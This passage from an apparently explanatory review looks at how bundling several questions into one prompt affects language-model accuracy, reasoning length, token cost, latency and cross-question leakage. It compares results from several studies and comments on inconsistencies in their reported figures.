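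But the studies also disagree about the same kind of question. On GPQA, Pan and colleagues found that R1 fell from 70.20% to an average of 64.63%, while Srivastava and colleagues found that it rose from 80% to 91%. The contrast is smaller for bundles of equal size. With five questions per prompt, R1 scored 60.7% in Pan's study (a loss of 9.5 points) and 84% in Srivastava's (a gain of 4). In Srivastava's study it scored 81% with 10 questions and 91% with 15, so nearly all of the rise comes from the largest bundles.

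A hundred questions in bundles of 15 make only seven prompts. If the two GPQA scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain of 11 points would be plus or minus 9.6 points. If the answers within a reply also had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to plus or minus 11.7 points and include zero. With 16 scores, three bundle sizes and two models, a few changes of this size could also arise by chance. The score of o1, tested in the same way, rose only from 79% to 82%. Much stronger evidence comes from the study by Pan and colleagues, in which 29 of the 30 models that took the GPQA test did worse with bundles on average.

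The two teams may not have tested the same model. Srivastava and colleagues identify R1 only as "deepseek-reasoner", which is the name of a service, not a fixed version. A later version would explain why it scored 80% instead of 70% with separate prompts, but would not by itself explain why bundling helped.

Time-outs could explain the gains from bundling. Counting them as errors is reasonable from the user's point of view, but a user can resend a failed question, and the researchers don't report how many separate prompts timed out. Three time-outs per hundred prompts would be enough to produce a three-point gain on a task. On GPQA, the separate replies averaged about 8,000 tokens after the reasoning ended, compared with a few hundred on most other tasks, even though the answer to a GPQA question is a single letter. Perhaps many of those replies ran on without giving a readable answer. In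 that case, bundling would have reduced unfinished replies, which is useful but doesn't make the model better at science.

Some of the study's scores also look wrong. R1's SciTab accuracy jumps from 71% with separate prompts to 98% in bundles of five, while o1's stays at 70%. If R1 had stayed at 71% on SciTab, its average gain would be 0.5 points instead of 2.2 in bundles of five, and 2.8 instead of 4.4 in bundles of 15. The average for both models in bundles of 15 would be 77.4% instead of 78.2%.

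R1's 42% on MATH500 is just as implausible, because the same model scored 97% in the study by Pan and colleagues. Its 80% on BBEH is nearly twice o1's score. If the two scores were swapped, R1 would look much like o1 on both benchmarks. A swap would not affect the average, but the possibility suggests that the table needs checking. The SciTab scores may also belong to another task.

The token counts raise a more serious doubt. They are averages given to two decimals, and in 56 of 64 cases the decimals are the same for R1 and o1. With separate prompts, for instance, the reasoning averages 7,489.94 tokens for R1 and 7,559.94 for o1 on GPQA, and 9,766.81 and 9,815.81 on MATH500. Two averages measured separately would share both decimals about once in a hundred times. Srivastava and colleagues do not explain the matches, so the token counts cannot be treated as independent measurements of two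 models, and at least one set may be wrong. They promise to publish all the model outputs, which should make it possible to check.

Yan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DRQA*, also found that reasoning gets shorter in bundles. They gave three models 500 problems from a mathematics dataset, first one at a time and then in pairs. The average output fell by 28% for R1, 32% for Qwen3 32B and 26% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. When they gave R1 up to 15 problems per prompt, the output per problem kept shrinking, and they describe the loss of accuracy as minimal.

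All three teams found signs that bundling makes R1 briefer. The evidence that bundling reduces accuracy only slightly is good for easy problems and mixed for those of medium difficulty. Only Pan and colleagues tested R1 on bundles of AIME-level problems, and the accuracy losses they found are too large and too widespread to be due to chance. The evidence that bundling makes reasoning models more accurate is much weaker. Apart from the jump on SciTab, the gains are two or three points, and time-outs could account for them.

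Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Later models can solve harder problems with less effort, and an AIME problem may be as easy for them as a GSM8K problem was for R1. If the losses depend on how hard a problem is for the particular model, they should now begin with harder problems, but neither study can confirm this.

### Training models to reason briefly

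If long reasoning interferes with solving the other problems in a bundle, models trained to be brief should lose less performance. Pan and colleagues tested several models trained this way with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on length as well as correctness.

| Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Separate | Bundles of nine |
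|---|---|---|
| R1 model, 1.5B | 83.4 | 22.4 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B (reward for correct answers) | 87.6 | 42.2 |
| L1-Max, 1.5B (reward also depends on length) | 83.4 | 67.1 |
| R1-7B | 93.0 | 49.4 |
| AReaL-boba-RL, 7B (reward for correct answers) | 95.0 | 38.1 |
| Efficient-R1, 7B (reward also depends on length) | 88.2 | 66.0 |

L1-Max did no better than the R1 model of the same size on separate problems, but it solved three times as many problems in bundles of nine. Efficient-R1 scored almost 5 points lower than R1-7B on separate problems but almost 17 points higher in bundles. Training only for correct answers improved DeepScaleR both on separate problems and in bundles, but it made AReaL-boba-RL better on separate problems and worse in bundles. A developer who tests only with separate prompts would not notice that loss.

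Shorter reasoning did not help on every benchmark. On GSM8K, bundling barely lowered R1-7B's accuracy (89.5% to 89.1%), but Efficient-R1 fell from 88.0% to 80.4%. A version of Efficient-R1 with a weaker bias towards short answers fell less, from 88.6% to 84.8%. On LiveCodeBench, both R1-7B and Efficient-R1 solved fewer than 3% of the bundled problems. The advantage of shorter reasoning therefore appears mainly on competition maths, where bundling lowered R1-7B's accuracy substantially and Efficient-R1 could still solve the problems with less working.

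Yan and colleagues used bundles to train a model to write shorter solutions. They collected the short solutions that R1 writes when problems are bundled, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to imitate them, and then tested it on separate questions.

| Source of the solutions that Qwen3 8B imitated | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average tokens on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
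| None (original model) | 95.7 | 96.0 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 9,662 |
| R1 with 2 questions per prompt | 96.7 | 95.0 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 6,363 |
| R1 with 3 questions per prompt | 93.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 | 26.0 | 3,795 |
| R1 with 5 questions per prompt | 93.3 | 69.7 | 46.5 | 9.3 | 1,289 |

This experiment bears on the dispute about bundles because it varies the length of the reasoning while keeping one question per prompt. On GSM8K, the model's output shrank from 1,879 tokens to 337, and accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. On AIME 2024, output shrank from 15,468 tokens to 2,487, and accuracy collapsed. The model evidently needed its long reasoning on hard problems but could drop much of it on easy ones. However, Yan and colleagues did not report the control of fine-tuning the same model on R1's solutions to separate questions, so some of the lost accuracy may come from imitating another model rather than from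 shorter reasoning.

A less direct method, Dynamic Reasoning Quota Allocation, worked better and gives the paper its name. The model learns to judge solutions instead of imitating short ones. Each training example shows a question, a solution by R1 and three verdicts to choose from: correct but longer than necessary, correct and concise, or wrong. A correct solution counts as too long if it came from a separate prompt and as concise if it came from a bundle. Reinforcement learning on more than 50,000 examples then rewards the model for choosing the right verdict.

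Although the training never asks the model to write a short solution, its solutions become shorter. The researchers tested the method on R1-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, using separate questions from six benchmarks. R1-7B used 30% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.2%. The smaller model used 33% fewer, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.7%. The reductions in tokens are large and appear on every benchmark, but the accuracy gains are small enough to be noise, especially as some benchmarks have only a few dozen questions. Still, there is no sign of the collapse that imitation caused.

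The results here also depended on the size of the bundles that supplied the concise solutions. On three maths benchmarks, R1-7B scored 78.4% before training. After training, it scored 79.6% with solutions from bundles of two, 78.4% with bundles of three and 76.6% with bundles of five. Its output got shorter as the bundles grew. With bundles of five, the loss was largest on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 53.3% to 49.3%.

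More recent work trains models on bundled problems. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a model has to solve several problems within one shared token limit during reinforcement learning. The reward depends only on accuracy, with no length penalty, so the model has to learn on its own how to fit its reasoning within the limit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) applies a similar method to two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three problems per prompt and a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The paper compares the resources this training uses with those used by ordinary training on single problems, which has a limit of 32,000 tokens.

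Their tests on nine maths benchmarks again use one problem per prompt, as do the main tests by Yan and colleagues. These experiments can show whether training on bundles makes a model more concise on single problems. Finding out whether it also makes the model better at bundles would require testing the trained models the way Pan and colleagues tested L1-Max and Efficient-R1.

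## How many questions fit, and what bundling saves

For short, easy questions, bundling the first ten into one prompt achieves most of the saving, and most of the loss in accuracy comes after that. The number of questions at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the task, the model and what counts as a correct result.

### Accuracy from 1 question to 64

Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, tested Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They grouped questions at random, put 1 to 64 of them in each prompt, and switched off the models' reasoning mode. Accuracy held steady or slipped slightly with fewer than 16 questions per prompt on AGNews, a news-topic benchmark, and with fewer than 8 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Beyond those sizes it fell steeply, especially for the smallest model. Some replies to the largest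 bundles also broke down into repetition or malformed text, which made them more expensive.

The limit of eight maths problems probably applies only to models that answer without written working. The shared prompt made up about 90% of the cost of a single GSM8K question, so little of the cost could have come from a written solution. In a later test, the researchers' own system, which chooses among these models, solved at most 27% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, lost almost no accuracy even with twelve of these problems in a prompt.

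### Two thousand items and one answer

Chen and colleagues tested ten prompt sizes, from 2 to 2,000 items. In seven of their eight tasks, the model counts something: odd numbers, positive film reviews, news articles about technology, paragraphs in English, mentions of people, uses of the word "women" in tweets, or passages where "apple" means the company. In the eighth, it solves short sums and adds up the answers. For the long news articles, the researchers stopped at 200 items.

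They describe the loss at around 20 to 100 items as slight, but that doesn't fit every task. With fewer than 50 items, the models' average success rate was above 60% on every task except the sums. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items. None got more than 40% of the overall answers right at 1,000 items or more, and success rates fell below 20% at 2,000. The table shows averages over all tasks and sizes. The last column comes from a second version of the experiment, which left out the four most expensive models and required the rest to label every item before giving the total.

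| Model | Correct overall answers (%) | Unusable replies (%) | Replies with a wrong label, second version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 1.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Grok 4 | 70.6 | 1.3 | – |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4 | 3.9 | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.3 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.5 | 2.9 | 21.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
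| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.3 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.8 | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.1 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.0 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.0 | 2.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 37.9 | 1.3 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7 | 4.2 | 13.4 |

Reasoning seems to help a lot. DeepSeek R1 succeeded far more often than DeepSeek V3, which has the same number of active parameters, and Qwen3-Thinking far more often than Qwen3-Instruct. A reasoning model can go through the items one by one before it gives a total. The prompt called for only a brief explanation from the other models before the total, so they may have had to estimate much of the count.

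These results look much worse than those for labelling tweets in bundles, partly because each reply is marked right or wrong on a single overall answer. As with joint accuracy, even a very low error rate per item can make most totals wrong at 2,000 items, so the collapse could happen even with very accurate labelling.

Many failures also came from counting. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong or unusable answer 62% of the time in the main experiment, but only 13% of its replies in the second version contained a wrong label, so it was apparently much better at labelling than at totalling the labels. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different prompts, but for every model in the last column, wrong labels were less common than failures in the main experiment.

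In the second version, unreadable replies became much more common above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. Some prompts were also too long for the model, mostly in the language task, because text in other languages usually takes more tokens than English. When an exact total or a list is needed, it is safer to ask for numbered labels in smaller bundles and have a program produce the total or list from them.

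### Number of items or length of text

A prompt with more items is also longer, so either the number of judgements or the amount of text could cause the decline. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using the twelve cheaper models.

They first made each item longer without changing what it said. After a film review, for example, they added seven repetitions of a passage that begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", marked as irrelevant. This raised the average length of an item from 136 tokens to 326. They left out the task on odd and even numbers, where each item is a single number, and stopped at 1,000 items. For a given number of items, success rates stayed broadly similar even though the text was more than twice as long. It made little difference whether the filler came at the start of each item, in the middle or at a random point.

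Next they varied the length of the real text by building some prompts from the longest items in each dataset and others from the shortest. Across all the results, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. (A value of −1 would mean that success always falls as the other quantity rises, and 0 that there is no such tendency.) But prompt length depends largely on the number of items. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation between success and length was always between −0.05 and 0.12, and never statistically significant.

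The first experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed only the length. The reported significance levels suggest that each correlation in the second experiment combines about 200 to 250 results from different tasks and models, which could hide an effect of length. The sums are very short but had low success rates, so their difficulty may offset any harm from longer text in the other tasks.

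Obviously irrelevant filler is also easy to ignore, but the extra table rows that hurt Codex in bundles contained names and numbers that it could confuse. Chen and colleagues' results show that extra text alone does little harm at these lengths, but they don't show that long documents are as easy to bundle as short ones.

Pipal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They kept 25 tweets in each prompt and asked for 4, 10 or 25 different labels per tweet. As a control, they asked for only four labels but added other text to make the prompt as long as the 25-label version. From this comparison, they attribute the loss of accuracy to the complexity of the task rather than the length of the prompt. A user who wants to limit errors should therefore count the judgements in a prompt as well as its tokens.

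### What bundling saves in tokens

Cheng and colleagues calculated the saving for prompts with K worked examples. If each example is as long as a new question with its answer, a bundle of b questions takes K + b units of text, and the cost per question is proportional to

$$\frac{K+b}{b}.$$

With twelve examples, a question takes 13 units in a separate prompt, 7 in a bundle of two and 3 in a bundle of six. Even in a very large bundle, it takes at least 1 unit, because the model has to read the question and write the answer.

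Without worked examples, bundling spreads only the cost of the instruction. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instruction, q in a question, r in the reasoning about it and a in the answer. If providers charge a price of p_in for each token the model reads and p_out for each token it writes, the cost per question is

$$p_{\text{in}}\left(\frac{S}{b}+q\right)+p_{\text{out}}\,(r+a).$$

Srivastava and colleagues use the same formula without prices. Prices matter because output costs much more than input. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, eight times as much, according to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026).

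Suppose the instruction has 200 tokens, each question has 50, each answer has 5, and an output token costs as much as eight input tokens. A question in a separate prompt then costs as much as 200 + 50 + 8 × 5 = 290 input tokens. In a bundle of ten, the questions share the instruction, so each costs as much as 20 + 50 + 40 = 110 input tokens. If the model also writes 3,000 reasoning tokens per question, both figures rise by 24,000.

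| Cost per question, in input tokens | Separate | Bundle of ten | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 290 | 110 | 62% |
| 3,000 reasoning tokens in both cases | 24,290 | 24,110 | 0.7% |
| Bundling cuts reasoning to 2,100 tokens | 24,290 | 16,910 | 30% |
| Bundling cuts reasoning to 750 tokens | 24,290 | 6,110 | 75% |

Sharing the instruction saves $315 per million questions with or without reasoning. That cuts the bill without reasoning from about $508 to $193, but it is less than 1% of the $42,500 bill with reasoning. For a reasoning model, nearly all the possible saving comes from shorter reasoning. The last two rows roughly match the reductions that Yan and colleagues found for pairs and Srivastava and colleagues found for bundles of 15. A half-price batch service would save 50% in the second row without combining any questions.

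The saving also follows a simple rule if the questions and answers stay the same length. If the shared text makes up a fraction f of the cost of a separate prompt, a bundle of b questions saves

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right).$$

A bundle of two tasks gives half of the maximum saving, a bundle of ten 90%, and a bundle of a hundred 99%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the shared prompt accounted for 59.5% of the cost on AGNews and 90.1% on GSM8K. Bundles of 16 news items therefore save 56% of the cost, and bundles of eight maths problems save 79%.

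Pipal and colleagues report a saving of about 84% with 100 tweets per prompt. By the same rule, ten tweets per prompt would have saved about 76%. In *PromptPack* (2026), a company used gpt-4.1-nano to tag advertisements, with a system prompt containing a long list of possible tags. Putting 20 advertisements in each prompt cut token costs by 89%, and the tags were just as useful for prediction. The shared text must have made up about 94% of the original cost, so this was an unusually good case for bundling.

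### Prompt caching

*Prompt caching* is now an alternative to bundling for avoiding the full price of repeated text. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that reused tokens are billed at roughly a tenth of the normal rate and that caching cuts waiting time by up to 80%.

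At a tenth of the price, caching saves as much on the shared text as a bundle of ten, but each question keeps its own prompt and no other question can affect its answer. The effect on the example with twelve worked examples is large:

| Cost per question (units) | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 13 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| With the examples cached | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

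With caching, separate prompts cost less than bundles of six do without it. The argument for bundling that Cheng and colleagues made in 2023 is therefore weaker today, although combining bundling with caching still saves the most.

However, caching requires a minimum prompt length, which *Don't Break the Cache* lists as 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twelve examples of 100 tokens each would just exceed the lower minimum, but a separate prompt with a 200-token instruction and a short question would not. Anthropic also charges 25% more than the normal input price for tokens it stores, and Google charges for storage by the hour. The discount may be smaller for older models, such as 50% for GPT-4o.

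Qu, Madden and Li (2026) point out in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching* that bundling can make a prompt long enough to qualify for prompt caching. The benefit is limited because only the matching beginning of the prompt can be reused. If a 200-token instruction comes first and different documents follow, at most those 200 tokens can be reused.

### Time

Cheng and colleagues found that bundling also saved time. Averaged over their ten datasets, Codex took 7.4 seconds per question with separate prompts and 1.7 seconds with six questions per prompt. These times include delays from rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send per minute.

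Qu and colleagues measured what takes up the time in requests to newer models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five tasks, each with 100 documents, were to pick out positive film reviews, ironic tweets and papers on a given topic, to name the emotion in a tweet, and to extract 41 kinds of information from contracts. They turned off reasoning and blocked caching by starting every prompt with a different random string.

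For D documents, they describe the total time as

$$\left\lceil\frac{D}{b}\right\rceil(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)+\beta_1 n_{\text{in}}+\beta_2 n_{\text{out}}.$$

The first factor is the number of prompts, D/b rounded up. β₀ is the fixed delay for each prompt, including the network connection and the wait for the server. β₁ and β₂ are the times to read and write one token, and n_in and n_out are the total token counts for the documents and the answers. Reading time was almost zero, and the fixed delay was between 0.3 and 1.7 seconds.

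For film reviews on Gemini 3 Flash, the delay was 1.04 seconds per prompt, and writing took 0.0043 seconds per token. A hundred separate prompts therefore take about 111 seconds, of which 104 are delays and 7 are writing. Bundles of eight need 13 prompts and take about 21 seconds, while a single bundle of 100 takes about 9. Bundling cut the measured times by a factor of up to 14, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 90%.

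The benefit is much smaller when the answers are long. A contract needs about 960 tokens of output, which take Gemini 3.7 seconds to write, so bundles of ten reduce the time per contract only from about 5.3 seconds to 3.9. Reasoning would have a similar effect, because at GPT-5.4's speed of roughly 0.01 seconds per token, 3,000 reasoning tokens take 30 seconds, while the fixed delay is about one second.

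These calculations add up the times of all the prompts, as if a user sent them one after another. A user who can send all 100 at once would have every review labelled in little more than a second, sooner than the single bundle would finish. Bundling saves time mainly when rate limits prevent sending the prompts at once, and Qu and colleagues recommend it then. They also cite *Sema* (2026), a database system that bundles table rows, for the finding that bundling can increase waiting time when a model runs on the user's own computers, because the software there handles many short prompts more efficiently than a few long ones.

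Long prompts also require extra computation, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Cheng and colleagues' formula for this work, computation per question is lowest when the number of questions is √2 times the number of examples, or about 17 questions with twelve examples, and would rise with larger bundles. But their formula leaves out the model's other calculations, which grow only in proportion to length, while Qu and colleagues include both. For a model with an internal width of 4,096, the comparisons would match the rest of the work only at about 49,000 tokens. A bundle of 100 short reviews has about 5,000 tokens, so the comparisons add roughly 10% to the work of reading it.

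Qu and colleagues' samples are too small to rule out modest losses, though they conclude that bundling does not meaningfully reduce accuracy on such tasks. At 90% accuracy on 100 documents, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so the study could have missed losses of two or three points. In the paper-finding task, only one of the 100 documents was relevant, which makes its score unstable. Bundling also caused little or no loss in F1 scores on contracts, whereas Gupta and colleagues found large losses on questions about contracts from the same collection. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither result can be safely generalized to other work with long documents.

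### Choosing a bundle size

Qu and colleagues choose the size at which one more document per prompt would save less than 0.02 seconds per document. Ignoring the small reading time, this gives

$$b^*=\sqrt{\beta_0/0.02}.$$

With a delay of 1.04 seconds, the result is 7.2. The paper reports a range of 5.8 to 9.2 across its 25 combinations of model and task, although the delays it lists imply 3.8 to 9.1. It recommends eight documents per prompt as a default. In the median case, bundles of eight achieved 89% of the largest measured reduction in time. This is close to what simple arithmetic would give, because bundles of that size eliminate 87 of every 100 prompts.

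This formula contains no accuracy at all, which is reasonable only if accuracy really stays flat. Xu and colleagues include it by minimising the cost of each correct answer:

$$\frac{C_S/b+C_q}{u(b)},$$

where C_S is the cost of the shared prompt, C_q the average cost of a question with its answer, and u(b) the accuracy at size b. Their printed version divides the cost of the whole bundle by the average accuracy, which would almost always favour separate prompts. The V-shaped curves they describe make sense only if the cost is per question, as it is here.

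They first cap the bundle size at the point where the shared prompt makes up only 1% of the cost, since larger bundles would save almost nothing more. Then they select 256 varied questions from a training set of 2,048. Finally, they measure accuracy at two sizes that divide the range into thirds, discard the outer third next to the less accurate size, and repeat until they find the best size. This takes far fewer tests than trying every size.

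Larger bundles can still meet this criterion despite a serious loss of accuracy. On AGNews, going from 16 questions per prompt to 32 reduces the cost by only 4%, but would meet the criterion even if accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Bundles of 16 would beat separate prompts even if accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. The criterion counts a wrong answer only as wasted money. If errors have further consequences, the user should set a minimum accuracy first and then choose the cheapest bundle size that meets it.

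Xu and colleagues use the resulting size only as a starting point. Their system, Robatch, also assigns each question to a model. Every question starts with the cheapest model at its most economical bundle size. Robatch then spends the rest of the budget moving questions to smaller bundles or stronger models, prioritizing the changes that most raise the estimated chance of a correct answer per unit of cost. In the paper's worked example, moving one question from a bundle of four to a bundle of two raises its chance from 60% to 65% and costs 0.9 units. Moving another to a stronger model raises its chance by 10 points but costs 9 units, so the first change has priority.

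On six benchmarks with Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Robatch was usually more accurate at the same cost than four existing methods adapted for comparison. Its advantage was clearest on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and small on easy labelling tasks. When the researchers allowed only one model, Robatch switched to separate prompts once the budget was large enough, so bundling saved money with these models but did not improve accuracy.

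The cheapest bundle size may also produce more failures. In *Best of Both Worlds*, labelling a dataset cost $7.00 with 10 items per prompt, $4.80 with 20, $3.70 with 40 and $3.40 with 50, but the share of items without a prediction rose sharply at 50. Dividing each cost by the share of items with a prediction gives an equivalent cost for a complete set of $4.99 at 20 items per prompt, $4.02 at 40 and $5.81 at 50. The job also took longer with 50 items per prompt (168 minutes) than with 10 (138 minutes). The paper chooses 20, which left 3.8% of the items without a prediction.

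## How one question affects the answer to another

Accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. If bundling turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 200 answers have changed. To find leakage, researchers have to compare the answers one by one. Leakage can take at least four forms, and the evidence for them differs:

- *A later question changes an earlier answer.* Two studies have isolated this effect, and it seems to be small when the questions are unrelated.
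- *An earlier answer changes a later one.* One study has isolated this by editing the earlier answers in a reply. The claim that mistakes spread from one answer to the next is still an inference.
- *The mix of questions shifts the model's threshold*, for example how closely a document must match a search before the model calls it relevant. A 2024 experiment isolated this in models that are now old, and the evidence for newer ones is indirect.
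- *The model gives an answer under the wrong number.* This is plausible, but there seem to be no measured rates.

### Swapping the companions

The most direct test is to keep one question fixed and change the other questions in the prompt. Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, so the right baseline is how often they change when the same prompt is rerun. Suppose a model marks a student's answer as correct 90% of the time with half of the possible sets of other questions, and 10% of the time with the other half. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while two runs each with a randomly chosen set disagree 50% of the time. The other questions account for the 32-point difference. If the model marked the answer as correct 50% of the time regardless of the other questions, both disagreement rates would be 50% and the difference would be zero.

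This works for any question with two possible answers. If p_c is the probability of a "yes" with companions c, and p̄ is its average over all companions, then

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathbb{E}\left[2p_c(1-p_c)\right]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_c).$$

The first term is how often the answers to a question disagree when the other questions in the prompt are changed, and the second is how often they disagree when the same prompt is repeated. The two rates are equal only if the other questions never change the probability of an answer.

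Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, ran a large version of this test. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged the harm in social-media comments, graded students' short answers and rated reviews from one to five stars. Each task had 2,000 items, which were randomly split into bundles of 25 and then reshuffled into new bundles. The models always chose the most likely token, so repeating the same prompt changed little. As a stricter baseline, the researchers also renamed the items' labels or reworded the instruction. The table shows how many yes/no decisions, such as whether a student's answer is correct, changed.

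| Decisions changed (%) | Harm: same bundles again | Harm: new labels or wording | Harm: new bundles | Grading: same bundles again | Grading: new labels or wording | Grading: new bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.9 | 4.6 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1.1 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 21.7 |
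| GLM-4 9B | 2.1 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 15.6 |

In one case, a student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3 4B graded this answer as correct in a prompt of its own and in one bundle, but as partly correct in two other bundles. It gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 85% each time. Rewording the instruction did not change the grade.

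Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the same two tasks. New bundles changed only 3% to 4% of decisions about whether a review deserves at least four stars, too few to meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. The models find this task easy, and few reviews are close to the cutoff. On harm and grading, by contrast, even decisions that a model was sure of in a separate prompt changed 6% to 21% of the time. With only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from those made in separate prompts.

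A normal accuracy check would have missed most of this. The researchers measured how well the models' ratings separate the items that people labelled positive from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bundling changed this score by between −0.033 and +0.010. If two sets of bundles each get 30% of the decisions wrong, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the decisions, depending on how many errors they share.

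Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast with a simple model in which each item has a hidden score and the decision is "yes" if the score is above a threshold. If a change of bundle contributes a share D of the variance of the scores, and the threshold is at the median, the share of decisions that differ is

$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

This gives 4.5% for a D of 1% and 14.4% for a D of 10%. A barely visible change in the scores can therefore reverse many decisions. The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed, but the model's predictions for patterns it was not fitted to were mostly within a point of the data.

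A new random bundle changes the companions' order and the item's position as well as the companions themselves, so these flip rates don't show how much depends on which questions share the prompt. When the researchers kept an item's position and companions the same but reordered most of the companions, 6% to 15% of decisions still changed. In their most precise runs, the choice of companions accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance that a new bundle contributes. Anyone who runs a swap test should therefore also try the same companions in a different order, to avoid mistaking an effect of arrangement for an effect of content.

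### Later questions and earlier answers

Son and colleagues tested whether a model answers the first of two tasks differently when it can see the second. They took the prompt for the first task alone and added either the second task's instruction or its text. The model still had to do only the first task.

| Accuracy on the first task (%) | Tulu 7B | Tulu 13B | Tulu 30B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
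| Multi-Step, first task only | 8.3 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 44.6 |
| with the second instruction | 8.5 | 25.3 | 36.2 | 46.3 |
| with the second text | 8.7 | 20.5 | 33.5 | 46.3 |
| Multi-Part, first task only | 7.3 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 36.7 |
| with the second instruction | 6.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| with the second text | 7.7 | 11.4 | 22.0 | 38.7 |

Accuracy fell in 4 of the 16 comparisons, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. Three of those falls came from adding the second instruction to a Multi-Part task, where neither task depends on the other. Across the four models, adding the instruction lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points on Multi-Part tasks and raised it by 3.2 points on Multi-Step tasks. This difference makes sense, because an instruction that builds on the first answer contains some information about what that answer should look like.

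The second text improved all four models' scores on Multi-Part tasks, by 2 points on average. But the two parts of these tasks are related, so the second text may simply have contained useful information. The ablation gives little reason to expect a benefit for questions as unrelated as the ones about Ali's money and the robe.

The same team's review of 107 cases that GPT-4 answered correctly only when tasks were bundled is weaker evidence. Son and colleagues suggest that a second task acts as a hint that the first one has an answer, which could explain the quarter of cases where GPT-4 gave no answer when the tasks were separate. But they reviewed only cases where bundling helped, so the review can't show how often a later task led the model to a wrong answer.

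Xie and Alanwar's data include a cleaner test with unrelated items. The model gives its verdict on the first item in a bundle before any other verdict. Reordering most of the later items changed 4.0% of these first verdicts, averaged over five models and two tasks, while repeating the same prompts changed about 1.1% of verdicts across all positions. Later questions therefore seem to affect an earlier answer, but not by much. In the other positions tested, reordering changed 10% to 12% of verdicts.

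Xie and Alanwar's models gave their verdicts without written reasoning, and neither study tested models that work through later questions before answering the first.

### Earlier answers and later questions

Srivastava and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to join the last letters of several words. When one question was asked on its own, the model reasoned correctly but wrote "nn yo" with a stray space, which counted as wrong. It answered the same question in the right format when it was bundled with similar ones. Srivastava and colleagues call this *pattern induction* and think that earlier answers in the bundle act as examples for later ones. A method called Auto-Demo Prompting uses the same idea deliberately.

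The explanation is plausible, but one example can't establish it. The other questions could have made the expected format clearer even without their answers, or shorter reasoning could have prevented the mistake. R1 gained at most four points on this task, so there were few such cases. All the bundles came from a single benchmark, so they don't show what happens when the questions have different formats.

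Choosing which questions to bundle together did not improve accuracy in a 2023 test by Cheng and colleagues. Averaged over five datasets, Codex scored 75.4% with random bundles, 74.0% when a clustering algorithm grouped similar questions, and 73.9% when another method chose deliberately varied ones. The grouping should matter if earlier answers serve as examples, but the researchers suspect that mistakes in those answers spread to the later ones and cancel any benefit.

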